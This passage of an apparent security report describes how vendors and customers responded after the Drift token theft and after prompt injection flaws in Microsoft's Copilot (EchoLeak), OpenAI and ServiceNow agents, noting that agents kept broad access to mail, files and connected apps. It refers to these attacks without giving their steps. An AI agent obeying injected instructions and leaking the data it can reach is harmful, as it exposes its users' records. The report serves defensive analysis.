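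### What vendors and customers changed afterwards

The clearest case of vendors withdrawing access followed the Drift theft. Salesloft revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August 2025, and Salesforce then disabled every integration with Salesloft's products, Field Effect reports. Google cut the connection between Drift and Workspace, and Drift was removed from Salesforce's app marketplace, according to Wiz. These steps stopped the theft, but customers who weren't at fault also lost access to Drift.

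Customers had to replace their tokens and passwords for every app connected to Drift. This locks out a thief who holds the old ones, but a new token with the same permissions gives the agent as much access as before. To reduce the harm from another theft, customers would also have to limit Drift to the records it needed.

Microsoft and OpenAI responded to the prompt injection flaws by closing the paths that researchers had used, and left customers' connected apps and permissions in place. ServiceNow's customers have to decide themselves whether to isolate their agents. The published accounts of these cases mention no customer that narrowed an agent's permissions afterwards. Some may have done so without it being reported, but the vendors' repairs gave them little reason to. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without any action by customers, and Copilot could generally still read the same mail and files.
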